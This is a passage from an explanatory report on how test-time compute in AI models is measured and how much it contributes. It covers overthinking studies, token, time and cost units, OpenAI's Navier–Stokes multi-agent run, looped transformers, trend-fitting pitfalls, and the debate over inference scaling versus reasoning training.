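Benchmark averages mix easy and hard tasks, but OpenAI also measured success on one very hard problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026) that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

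After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published the curve. Because the curve covers only one problem, any rise for a given model must come from a better chance of solving that problem, not from larger budgets making other, longer tasks possible. But OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the curve can't show how often more computation would solve other open problems.

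### When more thinking stops helping

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. They controlled reasoning length with budget forcing.

| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
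| s1-32B | 24.8% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 45.8% |

The researchers emphasise that each extra 500 tokens helped less than the last. Up to 8,000 tokens, this is what we would expect from logarithmic growth, where each doubling adds about the same amount. R1-32B gained 8.7 points from the doubling to 4,000 tokens and 7.3 from the doubling to 8,000. The doubling to 16,000 added only 1.1 points, so by then the curve was flattening even on a logarithmic scale.

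The final decline, which the researchers call overthinking, is less certain. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. On 198 science questions, R1-32B's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about five questions, between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens.

The researchers also report that 61 answers changed from right to wrong between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, while 43 changed from wrong to right. That would lower the score, but the reported accuracy rose slightly over the same range, so the counts and the scores can't both come from the same runs.

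Individual cases are more convincing. In one, R1-32B reached the correct answer, 220, then reconsidered how it had counted the boundary cases and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 changes from right to wrong and judged that the model had explicitly rejected a correct answer in 54.

The best length also depended on difficulty, ranging from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in another mathematics set to 7,500 for the hardest. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that overthinking depends mostly on the model, not on the question. The results from these small models are weak evidence about a frontier model that works for 200 minutes, because even 16,000 tokens take about five minutes to write at 50 tokens per second.

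*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, found that on problems of the same difficulty, a model's longer answers were generally no more likely to be correct than its shorter ones. The clearest exception was a task that involved finding the minimum number of steps, which requires an explicit search.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether larger models need fewer tokens. The researchers tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers. Larger models could handle longer lists, but their correct answers were not systematically shorter. In the task of looking up one item in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43% to 48% longer.

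Laber and colleagues didn't vary the budget, so their results don't show what a model gains from thinking longer. They do suggest that the savings McFadyen and colleagues found in newer models came from better training, not from size alone. But the evidence covers one family of older models.

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested models on a task where nobody can check the answer in advance. DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024, using price data, news, or news without company names. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten stocks and bet against the bottom ten.

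Low reasoning effort didn't reliably improve returns over minimum effort in any of the nine combinations of model and information. The largest estimated gain was 0.06% a day, with a confidence interval from −0.07% to 0.20%. In a smaller test with repeated runs, low effort reduced DeepSeek-Flash's returns on the anonymised news by 0.09% a day. Higher settings also did no better than no reasoning.

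The intervals are so wide that there could be valuable gains the results don't show. The models also did very different amounts of thinking. By the reported totals, GPT-5.6 Luna used only about 90 reasoning tokens per request at low effort, while DeepSeek-Flash averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning levels. The GPT result is therefore hardly a test of long thinking, but the DeepSeek result is harder to dismiss.

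### Which tasks reward long thinking?

Extra computation helps most when the model can recognise a mistake or a step in the right direction. On FrontierMath, models could run code to test their ideas, and telling them whether an answer was correct barely changed the gain from a larger budget (11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without). On HLE they had no tools, and feedback almost doubled the gain, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Part of that increase may come from guessing, since a model that learns its answer is wrong can try another.

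A model has no comparable test for medical advice or stock selection. It can't run medical advice to see whether a doctor would approve, and a stock's return is known only later and depends heavily on chance. Some tasks also need little reasoning. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a larger token budget didn't improve answers to a set of questions about real-world images, and sometimes made the answers worse.

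The gain from more computation also depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length made little difference on questions that the models almost always or almost never got right. It mattered on questions they sometimes got right, where accuracy was highest near the typical length of a correct answer, or slightly below it. This may also explain why models gained only 0.3 points from a larger budget on SWE-Bench Pro, even though they can run tests there. With 16 million tokens, they had probably already solved most of the tasks within their ability.

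Recognisable progress helps but is not always necessary. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture required a long and tedious construction with little early sign that it would work, and human experts had put more effort into trying to prove the conjecture than to disprove it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI models can explore such unpromising directions for longer without being overwhelmed. One success among many failed attempts was enough because mathematicians could check the finished proof.

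## How should growth in test-time compute be measured?

No single unit is enough, so a useful measurement includes at least the clock time and total tokens of each run, on the same tasks every time. In September 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents wrote in 88 hours what one agent would have needed about a century to write, so clock time alone would have missed nearly all the computation. Tokens, dollars and arithmetic operations can mislead in other ways.

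### Minutes, tokens, dollars and operations

Minutes are the right unit for how long a user waits, but they depend on how fast the provider runs the model. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI changed how it divides requests within its chips, which made token generation more than 20% faster. If a model writes without pause, that change would shorten a 200-minute response to 167 minutes or less.

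A token count doesn't depend on speed, but the same text can have different token counts in two models. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep the word "Leiden" whole or split it in two. "Leiden is beautiful in summer" then has either five tokens or six, so one model's reasoning can appear 20% longer than another's even when both write the same words.

Token counts also depend on whether they include only the text a model writes or also the text it reads. In a long agent run, the scaffold typically sends the earlier text to the model again at every step, so reading can make up most of the total. When McFadyen and colleagues converted published limits in tokens, steps and hours to a common scale, they estimated that a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. That is over 600 tokens per second, at least ten times as fast as leading models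 usually write, so the models probably read rather than wrote about 90% or more of those tokens.

According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, Steinberger, creator of the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens. The $1.3 million bill averages about $2.16 per million tokens. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to a price table in Vaughan's *GPT-5.5 Drops* (2026). Most of the tokens Steinberger used were therefore probably repeated text that OpenAI billed at a discount, and the agents probably wrote far fewer than 603 billion.

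Measuring in dollars puts a model's reading and writing on one scale, but prices vary even for identical work. GPT-5.5's launch prices ranged from half the standard rate for slower batch processing to 2.5 times that rate for priority processing. Steinberger's bill would have been about $300,000 without fast mode.

Different units can show opposite trends. Vaughan gives the hypothetical example of a request that takes 1,500 output tokens with GPT-5.4 and 800 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI raised the output price from $15 to $30 per million tokens between the two models but kept the time per token about the same. Tokens and writing time would fall by about 47%, while the cost would rise by 7%, from 2.25 cents to 2.4 cents.

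Arithmetic operations measure computation most directly, and neither serving speed nor price affects them. But the simple estimate, 2 × active parameters × tokens, requires the number of active parameters, which most leading developers keep secret. If a model could have anywhere from 32 billion active parameters (as Kimi K2.6 does) to 320 billion, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, which is as large as the rise from 20 to 200 minutes.

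### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once, and they found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. The effort used approximately 130 billion output tokens. On average,

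tokens per agent = 130 billion ÷ 10,000 = 13 million

speed per agent = 13 million ÷ (88 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second

time for one agent = 88 hours × 10,000 = 880,000 hours ≈ 100 years

The speed is plausible, since Epoch AI measured 30 to 60 tokens per second for leading models. But these averages are rough because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through and switched them to a newer version of its model when one became available. If the average agent worked for only half of the 88 hours, it would have written 82 tokens per second, and a single agent at that speed would have needed 50 years to write the same number of tokens.

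The table compares the run with the earlier hypothetical 200-minute chain of thought, generated at 50 tokens per second by a model with 100 billion active parameters. The number of parameters in OpenAI's internal model is unknown, so the table uses 100 billion for both. The costs use GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, based on a calculation by the software developer Simon Willison.

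| Unit | One 200-minute chain | Navier–Stokes run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 200 min | 5,280 min | 26 |
| Agents × clock time | 200 min | 52.8 million min | 264,000 |
| Output tokens | 600,000 | 130 billion | 217,000 |
| Cost of output at Astra's price | $30 | $6.5 million | 217,000 |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10²² | 217,000 |

The run used more than 200,000 times as many tokens as the chain but lasted only 26 times as long. Most of the increase in tokens came from the number of agents. There were 10,000, and each generated about 22 times as many tokens as the chain.

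OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which is consistent with the cost in the table. The list price is only a rough guide to OpenAI's own expense, because it includes any profit margin and is for a different model. The table also leaves out the cost of everything the agents read.

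In *Noam Brown*, a podcast interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) compared the 130 billion tokens to a person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, this implies that a person thinks at about 4.5 tokens per second, or roughly 200 words per minute. The same work can therefore take 88 hours, a century or 4,000 years, depending on who does it and how many work at once.

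A century of writing divided among 10,000 agents isn't equivalent to one agent writing for a century. Brown told Patel that working in parallel avoids an impractically long wait but is less efficient, because no agent has the whole context to itself. He also said there is little good science on teams of this size. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each, with the average agent sending one roughly every 20 minutes. Some of the 130 billion tokens must have gone into explaining work to other agents and reaching the same results more than once.

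The total also depends on what is counted as part of the run. Translating the proof into a form that software can check took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours, which brings the time to 105 hours. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it tried, more than double the number used for the successful attempt alone. OpenAI also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. The Navier–Stokes run took less than twice as long as that earlier run but used about 176 times as many agent-hours.

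People also steered the work. OpenAI used Codex to collect the most useful findings from different groups of agents, then used those findings to prompt other groups. The 88 hours were therefore not one uninterrupted stretch of thinking from a single prompt.

### Computation that adds no tokens

A model can also do more computation for each token it writes. In a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, the model repeats some of its layers before it produces the next token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Each token then takes about as much computation as it would in a 44-layer network but still counts as one token.

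The technology publication The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026). Raschka thinks Astra probably uses recurrent depth but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

Repeated layers change the formula for computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use

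operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters used once + r × parameters in the repeated layers)

where r is the number of passes. Consider a hypothetical model with 20 billion parameters that it uses once per token and 80 billion that it uses twice. It needs 360 billion operations per token, while the simple formula gives 200 billion. A chain of 600,000 tokens would therefore take 80% more computation than its length suggests.

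*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models that vary the number of passes through their repeated layers from token to token. If 70% of tokens take one pass and 30% take four, the average is 1.9 passes per token. Two reasoning chains of equal length can therefore require different amounts of computation. Clock time partly reflects this difference. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop adds to the wait because it is another full pass through the repeated layers and has to follow the previous one.

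At the same accuracy, Astra writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. Looping could contribute by doing work inside the network that would otherwise require more text. But Raschka finds it more plausible that Astra uses fewer tokens because it is a better model, so it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, a gap that nobody attributes to looping.

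Changes in model depth probably have a modest effect on a long-term trend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, greater depth has at most roughly doubled the computation per token since 2023, though models may also have become wider.

### Brown's case for performance-compute curves

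A stronger model may think for less time than a weaker one. Brown gave GPT-5.5 as an example in a June 2026 podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. At launch, OpenAI published the usual grid with one score for each model and benchmark, and some gains over GPT-5.4 looked small, such as the rise from 57.7% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro. Brown recalled that people doubted the new model for a few hours, until they tried it. He argued that the grid understated the improvement because GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5 at maximum settings.

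The size of this effect depends on how much a model gains from extra computation. Suppose that GPT-5.4 used twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points, a doubling adds 3, and GPT-5.5's lead would grow from 0.9 points to 3.9 at equal budgets. But McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only about 1 point per tenfold increase at the largest budgets on this benchmark. At that rate, the lead would grow only to 1.2 points. Unequal thinking times therefore matter most on benchmarks where scores still rise steeply with more computation.

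With reasonable scaffolds, GPT-5.5 and other current models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks, which is too long for evaluators to wait for scores to stop rising. Brown said that waiting was practical for GPT-3, which could not think productively for long. For current models, he wants evaluators either to set a budget in tokens, money or time, or to plot performance against computation. They could also measure the curve up to a feasible budget and project the rest, though he noted that there has been little research on this. The *EdgeBench* results are encouraging for short projections, but they don't establish that a 10-hour test can be used to predict the result after several weeks.

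Brown also warned that developers can make an old model look new. If software runs a model five times and a judge picks the best answer, that answer may score well above a single attempt. A fair comparison would give the original model the same total budget. Brown applied the same rule to software that routes requests among several models.

Brown has an interest in the argument, since it makes his employer's model look better. But ARC Prize had made a similar case in mid-2025. Its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* argues that developers can "buy" accuracy and should always report the cost with the score. On ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, o3 scored 60.8% at high effort for $0.50 per task, while an early version, o3-preview, scored about 15 points higher (75.7%) at 400 times the cost ($200). More computation didn't always help, as o3-pro cost $4.16 per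 task and scored 59.3%, slightly below o3.

### Four ways to summarise a curve

Comparing many models by their full curves is difficult, so researchers often reduce each curve to a single number. METR has catalogued ways to do this for tasks where researchers can measure how the score rises with spending. Its categories work for tokens or hours as well as dollars. Four of them are:

- Score at fixed expenditure, the usual benchmark result with the budget stated
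- Expenditure at fixed score, the smallest budget with which a model reaches a chosen score
- Returns to expenditure, the improvement from each additional amount or multiple of spending
- Expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person with the same money

In a hypothetical example, two models and a person each have a budget of x dollars for a task. For budgets of at least $1, model A scores 40 + 10 log₁₀(x), model B scores 30 + 20 log₁₀(x) and the person scores x/10.

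| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 40 | 30 |
| Score at $100 | 60 | 70 |
| Expenditure to score 60 | $100 | $32 |
| Points per tenfold increase | 10 | 20 |
| Expenditure horizon | About $680 | About $890 |

Model A would come out ahead in a comparison at $1, but model B would at $100. A fixed budget therefore works best when scores level off early, because the exact limit then hardly matters.

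The cost of reaching a fixed score measures efficiency. On ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% for about 4 cents per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.0% for about 57 cents, so Flash was about 15 times cheaper at that score. The metric is undefined for a model that can't reach the score at any price, so it works poorly for tasks that only the newest models can solve.

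When scores keep rising as spending increases, the returns to spending matter. For a percentage score, a suitable measure is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in spending. For a quantity without a ceiling, such as the speed of a program, METR suggests elasticity, which is roughly the percentage gain in performance from a 1% increase in spending. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling spending raises performance by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

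The expenditure horizon adds a comparison with people, measured in dollars rather than the hours of METR's better-known time horizon. It is the amount of spending beyond which people would achieve more than AI agents with the same money. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. It then ran six attempts with AI agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each attempt cost more than $10,000, and the resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

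Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these attempts, because the agents had constant access to expensive chips for testing their ideas. The cost of a long run can therefore greatly overstate how much computation a model uses for thinking. The curves also overstated progress because they tracked the best result so far. Training times vary by chance, so an agent could set a record through luck. When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements.

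The expenditure horizon stops being useful once a model beats people at every budget. It also depends on what the model is told about its budget. An agent told it has a week may start with a slow, ambitious plan that would give poor results if measured after a day. A curve from one long run can therefore differ from one based on separate runs with different budgets.

None of the four metrics measures how long models usually think, but they explain how reports of shrinking and growing computation can both be true. The compute needed to reach a fixed score tends to fall. For example, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with almost 90% fewer tokens. But the most compute a model can benefit from can rise. A claim that models went from 20 to 200 minutes is ambiguous unless it is clear which of these was measured.

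### How to fit a trend

A researcher who wanted to test the claim properly could proceed as follows:

1. Fix a set of tasks that software can check, from ones that the oldest model can solve to ones that the newest can't. Keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.
2. Run every model many times on each task with the same scaffold, tools and number of agents. Use the default or the maximum effort setting throughout, because "high" may mean different amounts of thinking in different models.
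3. Choose a success level, such as 50%, and find the tasks that every model solves at least that often. Compare thinking on these tasks first, and report harder ones separately.
4. Record the clock time, the tokens read and written, the cost and the serving speed of every run, including failures. Report the median and the longest runs, along with the number of runs.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of computation against the release date:

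log₁₀(computation) = a + b × months since the first release

doubling time in months = 0.301 ÷ b

Output tokens can be used as a proxy for computation if developers don't publish model sizes. Taking the logarithm of the token count turns steady exponential growth into a straight line and stops the largest values from dominating the fit.

Suppose that five models, released four months apart, have these median token counts:

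| Months since first release | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median output tokens | 60,000 | 90,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |

The best fit has b ≈ 0.066, so thinking doubles every 4.5 months and grows tenfold in about 15 months. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is wide, at roughly 3.4 to 6.8 months. Comparing just two neighbouring models would be much less reliable, since the rise from 90,000 to 250,000 tokens implies a doubling time of 2.7 months and the rise from 250,000 to 300,000 implies 15 months.

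Fitting the same trend to clock time instead of tokens would give a different result if serving speed changed. If the newest model generated tokens twice as fast as the oldest, its median run would take about six times as long, even though it used almost twelve times as many tokens.

### How a false trend can arise

Lists of record runs are probably the most misleading data, because the longest reported time tends to rise as more people use AI, even if the models think no longer than before. Suppose the share of runs longer than 200 minutes stays at one in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one that long is about 10% among 100 reported runs and over 99% among 5,000. Medians don't have this problem, provided that people report ordinary runs as well as remarkable ones.

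Average token use per solved task can also appear to rise because newer models solve harder tasks. For example, an old model might solve ten easy tasks with 10,000 tokens each, while a new model solves the same tasks with 5,000 tokens each and ten hard ones with 1 million each. The average per solved task would rise about 50-fold, although the new model uses half as many tokens on every task that both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this effect by repeating their efficiency analysis on only the tasks that all their models could solve, and their main conclusion held.

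Limits on time or tokens distort trends in both directions. If a test stops every run at 60 minutes, thinking time can't rise above that, and a model may seem to have reached a plateau. If the testers later raise the limit to 600 minutes, the longest runs may suddenly become ten times as long without any change in the model. Runs stopped at 60 minutes should therefore count as "at least 60 minutes" rather than be left out, because they are the cases where the model needed more time.

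Developers choose which runs to announce, and successful runs get more publicity. A record of announced runs can also mix different kinds of systems. A trend line from a ChatGPT answer in 2024 to the Navier–Stokes run in 2026 would combine the growth of single reasoning chains, a switch to thousands of agents, and a change from a public product to an internal research project.

A trend may also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks. Refitting the line with one task or model left out at a time is a simple check. If the doubling time changes greatly, the data are too sparse to support a trend.

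## How much of recent AI progress comes from longer thinking?

Longer thinking probably accounts for most of the jump in scores when reasoning models first replaced conventional ones, but for less of the progress since then. Nobody can give an exact share, because developers introduced longer outputs together with the reinforcement learning that made them useful. The share matters because a company pays for training once but for thinking on every task, so progress that relied on ever more thinking about the same tasks would soon become too expensive to use.

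### Larger tasks or a larger share of human cost?

In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons why a model's cost per task can rise. The model may be doing larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be spending more on tasks of the same size. He tells them apart by comparing the model's cost with a human's:

cost share = cost of the model's work ÷ cost of a human doing the same task

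Greenblatt counts a gain as "inference scaling" only if it comes from a higher cost share. Consider a hypothetical engineer who charges $120 an hour and a model that spends $2 on a 20-minute task:

| | Human time | Human cost | Model cost | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 min | $40 | $2 | 5% |
| Task 10 times as long | 200 min | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| Task 100 times as long | 2,000 min | $4,000 | $200 | 5% |
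| Same task, 10 times the spending | 20 min | $40 | $20 | 50% |
| Same task, 100 times the spending | 20 min | $40 | $200 | 500% |

Spending on the model rises from $2 to $20 whether the task becomes ten times as long or stays the same, so we can't tell from spending alone which has happened. If tasks get longer and the cost share stays at 5%, the model remains 20 times cheaper than the engineer however long it thinks. If tasks stay the same, the cost share can double only 4.3 times before the model costs as much as the engineer, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every six months. Some users would pay more than the human price for speed or for a result that no person could produce, but the human price is a practical limit for ordinary work.

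Both kinds of growth can also happen at once. If task length doubles every four months and the cost per task doubles every three, after a year the tasks are 8 times as long and cost 16 times as much, so the cost share has doubled. A commenter on the essay suggested comparing these two doubling times as a test.

Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. He thinks the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a partial exception, because some of the key advances behind it probably let models make good use of much more computation relative to human cost.

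### Has the cost share risen?

In December 2025, Ord addressed this question in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of time horizons at different levels of spending. He divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get an "hourly" cost, which he compared with a human engineer's rate of $120 at best. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, or 25 times as much for a horizon 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour.

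The GPT-5 figures are for a single model at different budgets. To find out whether progress is becoming more expensive, Ord compared different models and found that those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence. The sample was small, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, so its estimates may be several times too high.

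In the discussion of the essay, Greenblatt pointed out that METR's figures for small budgets show what an agent had achieved when its run was cut off early. An agent told that its budget was small might have worked differently and done better. Ord agreed. Hourly costs calculated this way can also be too high because the budget applies to every task, including those much longer than the horizon. Success on four-hour tasks raises the fitted horizon, so the budget needed for a two-hour horizon partly reflects the cost of four-hour tasks. We therefore can't tell from the chart whether the cost share has risen from one generation of models to the next.

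### Did progress speed up with reasoning models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for conventional models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line also started almost 5 points above the conventional one, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

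These trends give a rough upper estimate of what reasoning models added. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the best score rose by about 29 points, measured from the conventional trend line at the start to the reasoning trend line at the end. The conventional trend would have produced about 11 of those points. The other 18, or roughly 60%, came with reasoning models, but that figure includes new training methods and everything else that changed at the same time.

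Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. They did this for four measures of ability:

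- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

Across the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

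WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. If that explains the result, the acceleration is partly specific to the kinds of tasks used in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

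The acceleration may have begun before reasoning models were released. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That timing would rule out reasoning models as the original cause. But the analysis required the two trend lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump in September 2024 and may have started the steeper line too early to compensate.

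Conventional models were also improving quickly by then. In Epoch AI's data, their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year up to GPT-4.5, so their average gain of 6 points a year understates their later pace. The scores are uncertain, especially GPT-4's, which has an interval about 9 points wide. Even so, the 11-point gain is not far below the 14 points a year of reasoning models, so longer thinking may explain less of the acceleration than comparing 14 with 6 suggests.

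### What was reasoning worth in training compute?

Almost a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute a conventional model would have needed to match a reasoning model. The estimate, called the compute-equivalent gain, takes three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to benchmark scores for conventional models from one company.
2. Find the point on the curve where a conventional model would match the reasoning model's score, and read off the training compute.
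3. Divide that amount by the training compute of the conventional model on which the reasoning model was probably based.

For example, suppose a conventional model scores 50% and the curve predicts 73% with ten times the training compute. If a reasoning model built on it scores 73%, the gain is 10. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 relative to GPT-4o. Estimates for other models and for two mathematics benchmarks were broadly similar, though those for Claude ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

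A gain of 10 doesn't mean that anyone could have got the same result by training GPT-4o for longer. For very large gains, there may not be enough text to train on. The estimate also depends on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built on. For example, o3 may be built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The gain also tended to be larger when the reasoning model had more tokens to think with.

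Across the pairs of models that Epoch AI compared, scores showed essentially no gain on about 10% of benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They rose little for guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction. They rose much more for mathematics, perhaps because software can check the answers, which makes it easier to train on.

### Was it the training or the longer answers?

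Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The researchers assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. They attributed the improvement over 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off to training, and the further improvement with it on to longer thinking. The two contributed roughly equally, so if the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

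But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this using the same data. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths and read off what it would score with as many tokens as the older model used. He credited training with the difference between the models at that length and credited longer answers with the rest:

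| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction makes sense, and his figures are the best evidence that longer thinking drove the first jump, but they cover only one pair of models. The straight line also exaggerates the share due to longer thinking on the AIME questions, where scores are close to 0%, though Ord found that longer answers still contributed more when he used an S-shaped curve.

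A more basic problem is that the two causes depend on each other. Ord himself notes that reinforcement learning is what taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long. Suppose that the older model would have gained only 5 points on MATH Level 5 from answers that long. This figure is hypothetical, but conventional models did tend to go wrong in long chains. The scores, measured in points above the older model's, would be:

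| | Short answers | Answers 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0 | 5 |
| After reasoning training | 6 | 34 |

Ord counts the gain from training first, which adds 6 points, and then the gain from longer answers, which adds 28. In the reverse order, longer answers add 5 points and training adds 29. The same scores therefore attribute 82% of the gain to longer thinking in one order and 15% in the other. Most of the gain requires both changes, so no calculation can assign it to just one of them. Ord's order is the right one for working out what users have to pay, because they can't get most of the benefit without paying for longer answers.

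Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning is that it lets models use longer chains of thought. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in test-time compute would take about 10,000 times (100²) as much reinforcement learning.

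Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely through longer outputs but doubts the figure of 10,000. That figure rests on a few points in charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In a study with much less compute, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. Training can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't have done before with any amount of thinking.

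### Progress at a fixed cost

If longer thinking were the main cause of progress, scores should rise much more slowly when spending stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested this with prices and scores from April 2024 to November 2025. They first estimated how fast scores rose over time, then estimated it again while holding the cost of running the benchmark constant:

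logit(score) = a + b × time

logit(score) = a + c × time + d × log(cost)

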